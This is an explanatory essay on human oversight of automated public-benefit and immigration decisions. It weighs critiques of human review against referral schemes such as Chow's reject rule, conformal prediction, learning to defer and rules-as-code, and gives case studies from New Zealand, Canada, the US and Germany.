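Policies that ask for "meaningful" input usually call for reviewers to have the authority to disagree, to understand the system, and to weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Green replies that giving reviewers authority doesn't help if they override badly, and that explanations can increase trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. People also unknowingly give more weight to the factors the algorithm emphasises.

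This argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated system "an impossible task". She argued that organisations automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask the person it outperformed to check the machine. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

This seems right about predictions, which much of Green's evidence concerns. A judge who doubts a defendant's risk score cannot look up whether that person will be arrested next year. But eligibility often depends on a present or past fact that someone can check. An official doesn't have to outperform an algorithm to find out whether the mother at the departure gate left the country. The official does have to make the enquiry, though. By HMRC's account, staff rather than software suspended payments to the parents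 it later cleared.

Green's other main claim is that oversight policies make faulty tools look acceptable. His central example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and due process, but in 2016 it allowed judges to use the scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because if the scores change no sentences there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's worries remain.

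The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a score, like a witness's testimony, might prompt a judge to look again at the evidence without determining the sentence. Green argues more convincingly that the court treated the judge's presence as a remedy without asking whether judges correct the tool's mistakes.

Green makes a similar argument about overrides in general. If an agency expects its staff to overrule a tool often, it doesn't trust the tool and should improve it or stop using it. That argument doesn't quite hold for unusual cases, because a system that does well on ordinary claims may be worth keeping for them even if nobody knows how to fix it for the unusual ones. The agency should then hope that its staff often overrule the system on unusual claims.

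### Evidence first, then a vote

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in two stages before using it. Green does not want to remove the reviewer and leave the system to run alone.

The agency would first explain in a written report why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, its role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how strongly rigorous testing supports the algorithm. Only people should decide when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while a trustworthy algorithm can handle most of the decision-making when little discretion is needed. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

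If the plan includes human oversight, the report would also need evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick to run, and then with the officials who will do the job. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for example by tracking overrides. None of the 41 policies required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

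The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as they already do when they make regulations.

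Green's proposal would deliberately require agencies to have evidence for introducing an algorithm but not for continuing with officials alone. Officials can also make poor decisions, as the error rate in American food aid denials suggests, so Green's default is safest where officials do well on their own. Early tests with the public are of limited use for benefit decisions, because volunteers online don't know benefits law and can't phone the claimant.

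### Who takes the blame

Supporters of review want a person to answer for each decision. But that person can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator nearest to an automated system who takes the blame and so protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said on television that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the force's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

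Green thinks oversight policies let agencies and suppliers credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the operator when they don't. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that sorts job seekers, then answered critics by describing it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

This undermines the argument from accountability, which works only if the person answering for a decision had the power to make a different one. A clerk who has five minutes per file because of a caseload someone else set may not have that power. None of this shows that reviewers are bad at catching errors, since a reviewer could correct 95% of a system's mistakes and still take the blame for the rest.

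Corrêa and colleagues support oversight but share this concern. The AI Act requires agencies to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and to support them. The researchers argue that the Act's oversight duties are still mainly technical and that, without additional organisational duties, a disproportionate burden could fall on individual reviewers, the "last and weakest link".

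### The reply: review can be done better

Most defenders of review now accept much of Green's argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The report mostly lists mistaken assumptions about review, including the assumption that reviewers have real authority. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

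The EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still issue its decision unless someone has built a mechanism to stop it. Officials therefore can't assume that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Explanations don't solve this, because they tend to clarify routine decisions and may not expose the system's limits on outliers. This is a reason to review every decision, since someone has to find the unusual cases that the system doesn't flag.

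The EDPS concludes that reviewers need better conditions: a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to disagree without fear of consequences, and intentions that fit the job. Robodebt shows why intentions matter. According to the EDPS, many staff passed debt notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

Its suggestions include having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's output and having two reviewers assess a case independently. Agencies could also borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefit office could similarly insert invented claims with wrong outputs among the real ones.

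Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight "can fail easily" and may sometimes be impossible. They argue that organisations have to design, staff and evaluate it, and should judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They would also divide the work among officials who correct individual outputs, developers who look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. Someone looking at 300 odd refusals could notice that the form lacks a question, which a reviewer who sees only one refusal might miss.

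Good conditions for review cost money, and agencies often automate to save it. Checking a million claims for ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 officials working full-time for a year. At one minute each, about ten officials would be enough, but they would have no time to phone anyone. An agency that pays only for the one-minute check has done what Green predicts, even if a better-funded agency could achieve more.

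### Testing the reviewers

Green and the defenders agree that someone should measure whether review works. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for it to require randomised controlled trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. The article argued that if reviewers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well reviewers detect and correct errors. It also says public evaluation and approval before deployment should complement the reviewers' work, which is close to Green's position.

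Article 14 includes no such test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem and testing as likely to be complex. The ICO lists one modest option, a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful.

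A realistic trial would have to be large, because errors are rare. In the earlier example of a million claims, the system wrongly decided 5,000 unusual ones, or one in every 200 claims overall. Testers would need roughly 96 such errors to estimate the share that reviewers catch, give or take about 10 percentage points. At the natural error rate, that would take about 19,200 files. Testers could use fewer files by planting more errors, but people look harder when errors are common, so the trial would overstate the share that reviewers normally catch. At ten minutes a file, the full trial would take 3,200 hours, or about two officials working for a year, which a large agency could spare.

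### What each side would have to find

Reviewers can spoil correct decisions as well as repair wrong ones, and a trial would have to count both. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no. Let E be the number the system gets wrong and R the number it gets right. If reviewers correct a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly change a share w of the right ones, then

errors after review = (1 − c) × E + w × R

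Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong decisions than they introduce by changing correct ones. For example, suppose reviewers of a million claims correct half of the system's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions. Review would then reduce errors only if the system had decided more than about 38,500 of the claims (3.85%) wrongly.

| | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
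|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,800 | 9,900 | 19,404 | 29,304 |
| Unusual | 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 2,600 |
| All | 24,800 | 12,400 | 19,504 | 31,904 |

Review nearly halves the errors on unusual claims but makes the agency less accurate overall. To avoid lowering overall accuracy, these reviewers could wrongly change no more than about 1.3% of correct decisions. The figures are invented, and they treat an undeserved payment as being as bad as a wrongful refusal, which many people would dispute. But they show how Green could be right about the average case while defenders of review are right about the unusual one.

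Supporters of universal review would need to show that officials with normal caseloads correct many errors on unusual claims and introduce very few on ordinary ones. They would also need to show that review gets more unusual claims right than officials would by deciding those claims from the original file, without seeing the system's output. In the table, the system and reviewer together get 74% of unusual claims right. If officials working alone would get 80% right, the agency should give them those claims directly.

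Green's first claim holds only if reviewers do no net good even when they have enough time, real authority and practice on planted errors. Poor results from overworked staff wouldn't establish that, although they would show what happens when agencies adopt review without funding it. Green also claims that oversight rules make bad tools easier to adopt, citing cases such as *Loomis* and Detroit. A proper test of that claim would compare similar agencies with and without such rules, to see whether those with them buy worse systems or examine them less closely.

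Some people would want a human decision even if it were no more accurate, because they think someone facing a serious refusal is owed another person's attention. A trial comparing error rates couldn't refute that view, but it could measure how many extra wrongful refusals, if any, would result from acting on it.

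## Letting the system decide ordinary cases and refer the rest

In the example of a million claims, a ten-minute check of every decision would occupy about 100 officials for a year, although the system had already decided 97.5% of the claims correctly. Supporters of selective automation would instead let the system decide the claims it handles well and refer the others to officials, who would then have time to read the whole file and phone the claimant.

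New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), illustrates how much time this could free. According to eHealthNews.nz, it once needed 60 staff to process more than two million claims a year by hand. If each worked 1,670 hours a year, they had about three minutes per claim. ACC's *How we assess claims* classes 1.8 million of the two million as clearly within the rules, such as a claim for an ankle sprained by tripping while walking a dog. If software approved all of these, the same 60 people would have about half an hour for each remaining claim.

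Referral helps unusual claimants only if the agency keeps enough staff to spend more time on their claims. ACC began approving claims automatically in September 2018, and in the first week the system accepted 60% of 33,000 claims, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). At that rate, 60 staff would have seven and a half minutes for each referred claim. But ACC's chief operating officer did not rule out job cuts, and a team of 24 would be back to three minutes.

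Referral can help even if the system chooses the claims imperfectly. Suppose it refers half of the 10,000 unusual claims and, by mistake, 5% of the ordinary ones. Officials would receive 54,500 files, only 9% of them unusual. Spending an hour on each would take about 33 people, a third of the staff needed to check every claim for ten minutes. But the other 5,000 unusual claims would never reach an official, so the benefit depends heavily on how the system decides what to refer.

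### Chow's rule

The standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, is to refer a claim when the expected loss from deciding it automatically exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose an agency assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongful refusal, 1 to a wrongful grant and 0.5 to a review, and assumes that a review always reaches the right answer. Let p be the probability that the claimant is eligible.

- Refusing automatically has an expected cost of 10p.
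- Granting automatically has an expected cost of 1 − p.
- Referring costs 0.5.

Refusing has a lower expected loss than referring when 10p is less than 0.5, where p is the chance of eligibility, so the system refuses when p is below 5%. Granting has a lower expected loss than referring when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so the system grants when p is above 50%. It refers everything in between.

| Chance of eligibility | Cost of refusing | Cost of granting | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
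|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 45% | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Grant |

These thresholds depend on costs that somebody has to choose. If the agency set the cost of a wrongful refusal at 50 instead of 10, the refusal threshold would fall from 5% to 1%, while the grant threshold would stay at 50%. If the agency kept that cost at 10 but a review cost more than about 0.91, the system would never refer a claim, because deciding even the most doubtful one automatically would cost less.

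The rule also allows some wrongful refusals. If 1,000 claimants each have a 4% chance of being eligible, the system refuses them all, including about 40 who are eligible. Those errors cost 400, while reviewing all 1,000 cases would cost 500. Someone who thinks no eligible person should lose a benefit without a human decision will reject this result, but could still use the rule to choose between granting and referring.

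Textbooks usually treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which makes the referral band symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example that assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and 0.2 to a referral. The system then answers yes when the probability is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and refers the rest. To apply this, an agency needs to know only which side of each threshold a claim falls on. Probabilities of 88% and 96%, for example, lead to the same action.

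*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) allows some mistakes to be treated as worse than others, as in the benefits example. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the penalty for referral varies from case to case. That matters in public administration because a review also burdens the claimant, who has to wait for it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's visa system, quotes a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for a birth in November. A review that delayed their visas until December would harm her much as a refusal would.

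ACC does something like setting the cost of an error case by case. When a claim narrowly misses the score for automatic approval, another model estimates how complex and expensive it is likely to be. ACC (2018) explains that the system approves low-complexity claims at this point because they are cheap and further consideration would add little. In Chow's terms, wrongly granting one would cost too little to justify a review.

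This assumes that the probabilities are right. For the claimant whose neighbours had collected £4,000 for a funeral, the fraud model put the probability of an undeclared job at almost 1. If an undeclared job ruled out the benefit, a system using Chow's rule would treat the claimant's chance of eligibility as almost zero and refuse the claim automatically.

### When reviewers also make mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, which adds to the cost of referring. Suppose they wrongly refuse a share e of the eligible claimants they see and wrongly grant the same share of the ineligible ones. The expected cost of a referral becomes

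0.5 + 10 × e × p + 1 × e × (1 − p)

and the thresholds move.

| Reviewers' error rate | Refuse below | Refer | Grant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.6% to 21% | 21% |
| 20% | 8.5% | 8.5% to 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 9.1% | never | 9.1% |

The upper threshold changes most. If a claimant has a 40% chance of being eligible, granting the claim has an expected loss of 0.60. Review would have an expected loss of 0.50 if officials made no errors, but this rises to 0.96 if they are wrong 10% of the time, mainly because they might refuse someone who qualifies. The system should therefore approve the claim, even though the claimant is probably ineligible. This follows from treating a wrongful refusal as ten times as bad as a wrongful grant.

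With these costs, referral stops being worthwhile once reviewers are wrong more than 22.5% of the time. To set the thresholds properly, an agency therefore needs to know its reviewers' error rate on the claims it refers, which may be higher or lower than their error rate on an ordinary caseload.

### Coverage and errors among decided claims

Engineers use the term selective prediction for a system that may decline to answer. They judge it by its coverage, the share of claims it decides, and its error rate, the share of those decisions that are wrong. Both figures are needed because a system can get a very low error rate by deciding only the easiest 1% of claims, or full coverage by never referring any. Raising the confidence needed for an automatic decision usually lowers both coverage and the error rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common way to display this trade-off,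 a curve that plots the error rate against the share of cases referred, but does not recommend a particular balance.

ACC published enough figures to draw part of such a curve. It tested its approval model on a tenth of the claims from the last six months of 2016 and counted how many of the diagnoses the model would have approved were later declined.

| Share approved automatically | Minimum score | Diagnoses approved | Later declined | Share later declined |
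|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.91% | 12,840 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 99.71% | 64,199 | 60 | 0.09% |
| 80% | 99.09% | 102,718 | 218 | 0.21% |
| 90% | 97.73% | 115,558 | 409 | 0.35% |

The error rate among added claims rises quickly as coverage expands. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% adds 12,840 diagnoses, of which staff later declined 191, or 1.5%. That is nearly 100 times the rate in the safest tenth. An agency choosing its coverage should look at the errors among the claims it would add, because the overall rate will still look excellent.

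These figures overstate the model's mistakes. ACC says that most of the later refusals followed new information, such as a changed diagnosis, and that only a small percentage were claims the model should not have approved. But the model learned from past staff decisions, so repeating a mistake that staff habitually made would count as a success. The system can approve or refer a claim but never decline it, so wrongful refusals can happen only among the claims that go to staff, and the table contains none.

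### How a system can detect an unfamiliar claim

Chow's rule refers claims whose outcome is in doubt. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, where a case is unlike the training data. In ACC's example of a complex claim, a hiker falls off a cliff and gets a hernia. This claim is ambiguous. ACC has seen plenty of hernias, but accidents seldom cause them, so someone has to investigate. A claim for a diagnosis that ACC has seen only twice is novel, regardless of the outcome of those two claims.

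Most systems can output the probability of the most likely outcome, and the simplest method is to refer a claim when that probability is low. This works for ambiguous claims but can fail completely on novel ones, as it does with the funeral money.

Another method is to train several models, for instance on different random samples of past claims, and refer a claim when they disagree. This would help the 58-year-old part-time worker in the earlier example, where one model had learned to refuse part-timers and another to refuse students. The two models disagree about her claim, so an official would see it. However, this works only if the agency happens to have trained both. Ten copies of the logistic fraud model, each fitted to a slightly different sample, would all put the probability of fraud in the funeral money case near 100%, so the case would not be referred.

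Measuring distance avoids that problem because it doesn't use the model's answer. The system measures how far a claim is from the most similar claims in the training data and refers it if the gap is unusually large. Past deposits went up to £1,000, so the £4,000 claim is £3,000 from its nearest neighbour, and the system would refer it to an official. When claims contain more than one fact, somebody has to decide how to combine the differences, including whether £500 in income is a larger or smaller difference than one child. A poor choice can make a claim look strange because of an irrelevant detail, or ordinary because its one strange fact counts for little among 60 normal ones.

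Density scores are similar, but they estimate how common a combination of facts is among past records. They can detect unusual combinations of facts that are each ordinary on their own. For example, many claimants are 19 and many receive a widow's pension, but very few 19-year-olds receive one. When records have hundreds of fields, though, almost everyone is unusual in some way, and most of those oddities have nothing to do with eligibility.

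An energy score uses the raw scores that a model produces before converting them into percentages:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(score) over all categories)

Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar case. In the asylum office's dialect software, one applicant's scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give an energy of about −2.4. A second applicant speaks a fifth dialect, and all four scores are 5 points lower, which gives an energy of about 2.6. The official would see "69%" for both, but the system could use the difference in energy to refer the second applicant.

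Energy still works only if the model produces low scores for unfamiliar cases, and nothing guarantees that it will. In the fraud model, if "no undeclared job" has a score of 0 and "undeclared job" has a score of z, the £4,000 deposit has an energy of about −17, while the lowest value for any past claimant is about −2.1. Because lower energy is taken to mean a more familiar case, this measure ranks the strangest claim the agency has ever received as the most familiar.

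Simple checks on individual fields can identify claims that need human review without any statistical calculation at the moment of decision. For example, ACC's system always sends a claim to staff if the claimant's age is negative or the claim arrived more than 360 days after the accident. ACC also has codes for more than 80,000 diagnoses, many of them rare. If a diagnosis has appeared in fewer than 30 past claims, or staff have accepted fewer than 20 claims with it, the system gives it a score of −1234.5, which is low enough to rule out automatic approval. A single doubtful diagnosis sends the whole claim to staff, as when a claim lists both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning.

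These checks are easy to explain and hard for a model to override even when its confidence is high, but someone has to think of each one first. The law requires an injury to have been caused by an outside force. After an audit found approved claims that didn't meet this requirement, ACC added words such as "yawn" to the terms that make automatic approval less likely. Before that, a person who hurt their jaw by yawning could look the same to the system as any other claimant with a jaw injury.

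None of these methods can detect a fact that never entered the record. The parent who came home by ferry has the same flight data as one who stayed abroad, so both will get the same scores. In such cases the claimant may be the only one who knows that the claim is unusual. Under Germany's Fiscal Code, the tax return has a field for information that a taxpayer wants considered, and an entry there is a reason for an official to process the return. A family questioned over a flight could write "we came back by ferry" in a similar field.

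Experiments would have to measure how often these signals pick out the claims a system gets wrong. They are also likely to refer many claims that the system would have decided correctly, because a system can be right about an unfamiliar claim.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike the other methods, conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee. The system outputs every plausible answer instead of picking one. It decides the claim if there is only one plausible answer and refers the claim to an official if there is more than one.

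Suppose an agency wants the output to include the right answer for 95% of claims. A common version of the method has four steps.

1. Set aside 999 past claims that played no part in training and whose correct outcomes the agency knows.
2. For each one, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. This mismatch score is near 0 if the model was confident and right, and near 1 if it was confident and wrong.
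3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the 950th. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new claim, keep every outcome whose mismatch score would be 0.8 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives a new claimant a 90% chance of being eligible, the system rules out "ineligible" and approves the claim. If the model gives a 65% chance, the system does not rule out "ineligible", which has a 35% chance, so it sends the claim to an official.

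If the new claim comes from the same process as the 999 old ones, its mismatch score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the output includes the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model will produce a higher cutoff, so the output will include more answers and the system will refer more claims.

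The guarantee requires the old claims and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. This condition fails when the caseload changes. If all 999 old claims came from employees, and then self-employed hairdressers start to apply, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method includes no check that would alert the agency. The condition is therefore most doubtful for out-of-distribution claims, where an agency would most want a guarantee.

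The 95% is also an average over everyone, so the rate for a small group can be only 50%. Statisticians call this rate coverage, meaning here the share of claims for which the output includes the right answer, not the share that the system decides.

| | Claims | Right answer included | Claims where it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 95.45% | 45,000 |
| Unusual | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
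| All | 1,000,000 | 95% | 50,000 |

With two possible outcomes and a cutoff of 0.8, the output always contains at least one outcome. If the right one is missing, the output contains only the wrong one, and the system acts on it. So half of the unusual claimants would get a wrong automatic decision, while the agency could truthfully report that its 95% guarantee held.

With a 95% success rate, more than 5% of the automatic decisions are wrong. A referred claim always counts as a success because its output contains both answers, so all 50,000 failures are among the claims that the system decides. If it refers 30% of the million claims, it decides 700,000 and gets 7.1% of those wrong.

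The agency can partly fix this by calculating a separate cutoff for each group, which gives each group its own 95% guarantee. To do this, it has to know which group a claim belongs to and have past claims from that group to set aside. With fewer than 19 such claims, the system can guarantee 95% only by keeping every possible answer, so it refers every claim in the group. Referral is a sensible default for rare claims, and close in effect to ACC's minimum of 30. But separate cutoffs don't help people whose claims are unusual in a way that nobody has defined as a group.

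### Learning to defer

The methods so far estimate whether the system is likely to be wrong, but give little indication of whether an official would do better. Learning to defer uses past human decisions to estimate that too. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, and researchers usually set it up with penalties that depend on both the case and the expert who would receive it.

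Suppose that all errors are equally bad, and that an hour of anyone's time is worth spending if it prevents at least three errors per 100 claims. An agency has estimated the following error rates.

| Kind of claim | System | General officer | Medical specialist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages from four employers | 20% | 22% | 24% | System |
| Resignation to care for a parent | 12% | 4% | 6% | General officer |
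| Rare disease | 30% | 25% | 8% | Medical specialist |

A rule based only on the system's uncertainty would refer the wage claims before the resignations, because the system is wrong more often on wages. Officers are much better than the system at judging why somebody resigned but slightly worse at adding up wages, so referring the wage claims would take time and add errors.

Training a system to decide some claims and refer others to an official means minimising a combined loss. For each past claim, the loss counts the system's error if the system decides, or the official's error plus the official's time if it defers. This loss is hard to minimise directly because the system must either decide or defer, with no option in between. Engineers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and much of the research is about proving that a system that does well on the surrogate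 also does well on the original loss.

An agency will probably find the data a greater obstacle than the mathematics. It needs many past claims with an official's decision and, separately, the correct outcome. Agencies often have only the official's decision and treat it as correct, so officials appear never to make mistakes and the system cannot learn where they tend to err. For an unusual claim, the agency also has few examples of how officials handled similar ones, so the estimate of the official's skill is as unreliable as the system's own prediction.

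Staff and caseloads change too. The records might come from officers who saw mostly simple claims, and their accuracy could change once the new system sends them only hard ones. A specialist who receives every rare-disease claim will soon have a backlog, so an agency also has to limit how many claims each person receives.

### Referral in Canada, Medicaid and Germany

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used referral for visitor visas since 2018. It started with applications from China and India and extended the method to all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Its models sort the applications and approve eligibility for straightforward ones, such as some from people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. An officer then checks every approved applicant for security and criminal problems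 and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer also decides eligibility.

The system makes eligibility assessments 87% faster in simple cases, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The models cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. But an officer may guess that something is wrong with a referred file because the system didn't approve it. IRCC tries to prevent this by training officers not to treat a lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It also doesn't show them the sorting rules or the system's analysis of a file, as Das and colleagues found in the department's impact assessment.

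Withholding the system's analysis protects the officer's independence, but it also hides why the system referred the file. If the reason was a very rare kind of document, the officer would have to discover that alone. An agency could give the officer the reason without any score, for example "no similar employer in past applications".

Das and colleagues also report that the model is a decision tree. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Outsiders benefit little from this, since the impact assessment gives little detail about which facts the tree uses or how it sorts applications by complexity. IRCC has officers fully review some of the applications that the system would have approved. Without this check, nobody would look at these applicants' eligibility again unless an officer happened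 to notice a problem.

Most of Canada's other immigration tools that approve eligibility follow the same pattern, but a few go further. For some electronic travel authorisation applications, software makes the final approval decision using only rules that officers wrote, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

New work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme, will require states to check more often whether people are working or exempt. Exemptions for carers or people with medical conditions can be complicated. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid is a working group of clinics, insurers and technology companies. Its *Use Case Best Practice Guide* recommends human review of low-confidence denials and edge cases before anyone loses coverage. The guide does not describe a system that a state already runs.

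One of the group's ideas is to sort people by how confident the system is that they are eligible.

| Confidence in eligibility | Next step |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Streamlined approval |
| 80% to 94% | A person confirms |
| Below 80% | Ask for more information |

The guide doesn't derive these thresholds from costs, but Chow's rule can be used to work out the costs they imply. Assuming perfect reviews, approving only above 95% would make sense if a wrongful grant cost 20 times as much as a review. In the earlier example, it cost twice as much and the threshold was 50%. A year of health cover may well cost more than 20 reviews, but the calculation should also count the harm to eligible people who wait for care.

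The bottom row may be a problem for unusual claimants. A carer whose situation doesn't match any standard document could easily score below 80% and be asked for more paperwork before anyone considers the case. According to the guide, eligible people can lose coverage because of gaps in their documents.

Other parts of the guide limit that risk. It would prohibit fully automated denials, however confident the system is, and require a trained caseworker to make the final decision before anyone loses coverage. If wage data were missing or 60 days old, the system would mark the case as uncertain and could not remove the person until someone had read the file. Reviewing every denial is safer than reviewing only low-confidence ones because it also covers confident mistakes like the one about the funeral money. But it means more reviews, and the guide warns that staff will override alerts by reflex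 if every case produces one.

The share of cases a system decides alone can stay low for years, as it has in Germany's income tax offices. Lawmakers introduced fully automatic processing in 2016, partly to make up for shrinking staff, according to *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), an answer from Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen). In 2024, software alone handled 16.7% of income tax assessments, up from 12.9% in 2022, the federal government reported in the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). North Rhine-Westphalia has been testing a model since May 2025 that looks for returns nobody needs to check, so that staff have more time for complex ones, according to Gestaltende Steuerberatung's *KI in der Steuerveranlagung* (2026).

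German tax offices also select some returns at random for officials to examine, which can reveal errors that the warning signals missed. This works only if officials examine the returns properly, and Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, found in 2022 that they often did not. It also found that the referral system still had faults more than ten years after its introduction. The state's finance ministry first declined to set up special quality teams, then told the state parliament in late 2024 that it had covered the subject in training. By June 2025 the ORH considered its concerns largely addressed, according to its *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025).

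## Restricting automation to fixed rules and favourable decisions

Referral helps an unusual claimant only if something in the system flags the claim. The alternative, which does not require detecting unusual claims, is to decide in advance which kinds of decision software may make alone. If the law barred software from refusing benefits on suspicion, a human would decide the case of the claimant with £4,000 of funeral money, even though the fraud model gave a very high probability of an undeclared job.

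Supporters of this approach propose different limits. Some would automate only what people can write down as explicit rules. Others want legislation to reserve judgement for officials, and others would let software grant claims but never refuse them. These limits are compatible, and Finnish law contains elements of all three.

### Turning a statute into a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of a 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. Each rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions. In simplified form, the first section of the act becomes:

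x is a British citizen if
- x was born in the UK after the act took effect, and
- at that time a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To establish that Peter is a citizen, it finds a rule with that conclusion and checks whether each of the rule's conditions is met, using other rules, stored facts or the user's answers. It can then list every rule it used, so someone who disagrees can see which provision to dispute.

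The researchers repeatedly had to revise earlier rules because of later sections of the act. One section covers children born after a parent's death. Another lets a couple's later marriage make their child legitimate, which affects whether the act treats the man as the father. The program therefore had to record who was a parent on a particular date, and the researchers had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

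The best argument for encoding the law is that it can handle rare cases as reliably as common ones. A predictive model learns little about children born after a parent's death, because few past cases involve them. Someone encoding the statute finds them by reading section 48, and the resulting rule works as well for one child a year as for 100,000. But this advantage covers only cases that the legislators thought of.

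Supporters of publishing legislation as code, an approach called rules as code, also hope to find gaps before a law takes effect. Sergot and colleagues found one when they encoded the nationality act. A baby found abandoned in the UK is presumed to be a citizen, but the parents may turn up later and prove to be neither citizens nor settled. The act had no provision for withdrawing the child's citizenship, and only Parliament or a court could fill that gap.

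### A unless B, unless C

Statutes often state a general rule, then an exception, then an exception to the exception. Consider a simplified version of the warehouse worker's claim. Someone who has lost a job and earned enough gets unemployment benefit, unless they resigned, unless they resigned to care for a sick relative. In code, this takes three rules:

1. Pay if the claimant earned enough and is not disqualified.
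2. The claimant is disqualified if they resigned and are not excused.
3. The claimant is excused if they resigned to care for a sick relative.

Prolog treats "not disqualified" as true when every attempt to prove "disqualified" fails. Under this rule, called negation as failure, the program treats anything it cannot prove as false.

| Did the claimant resign? | To care for a relative? | Result |
|---|---|---|
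| No | Does not arise | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | Unknown | Refuse |
| Unknown | Unknown | Pay |

Missing information has opposite effects at the two levels. The program pays if it cannot establish that the worker resigned, but refuses if it can establish the resignation and not the reason for it. A form with a box for "resigned" but no space to mention the father's stroke would therefore lead to a refusal, even though every rule translates the law correctly.

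The remedy is to treat "no" and "unknown" as different answers. The program would refuse the claim only if someone had answered that the resignation had nothing to do with care, and would otherwise refer it. The program can do this without an estimate of confidence, but only if a programmer anticipated the question.

Sergot and colleagues found that the same assumption could reverse the law's meaning. The act presumes that an abandoned baby has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. In a straightforward encoding, the program cannot prove that the unknown parents qualify, so it treats them as not qualifying and denies the baby citizenship. Testing on babies with known parents would not have revealed this mistake. The researchers worked around it by having the user supply the negative facts.

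### Words that no rule defines

The nationality act also depends on phrases it does not define, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues did not try to encode these phrases, but their program could give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This answer does not overstate what the program has established, but it leaves the hard part of the claim undecided.

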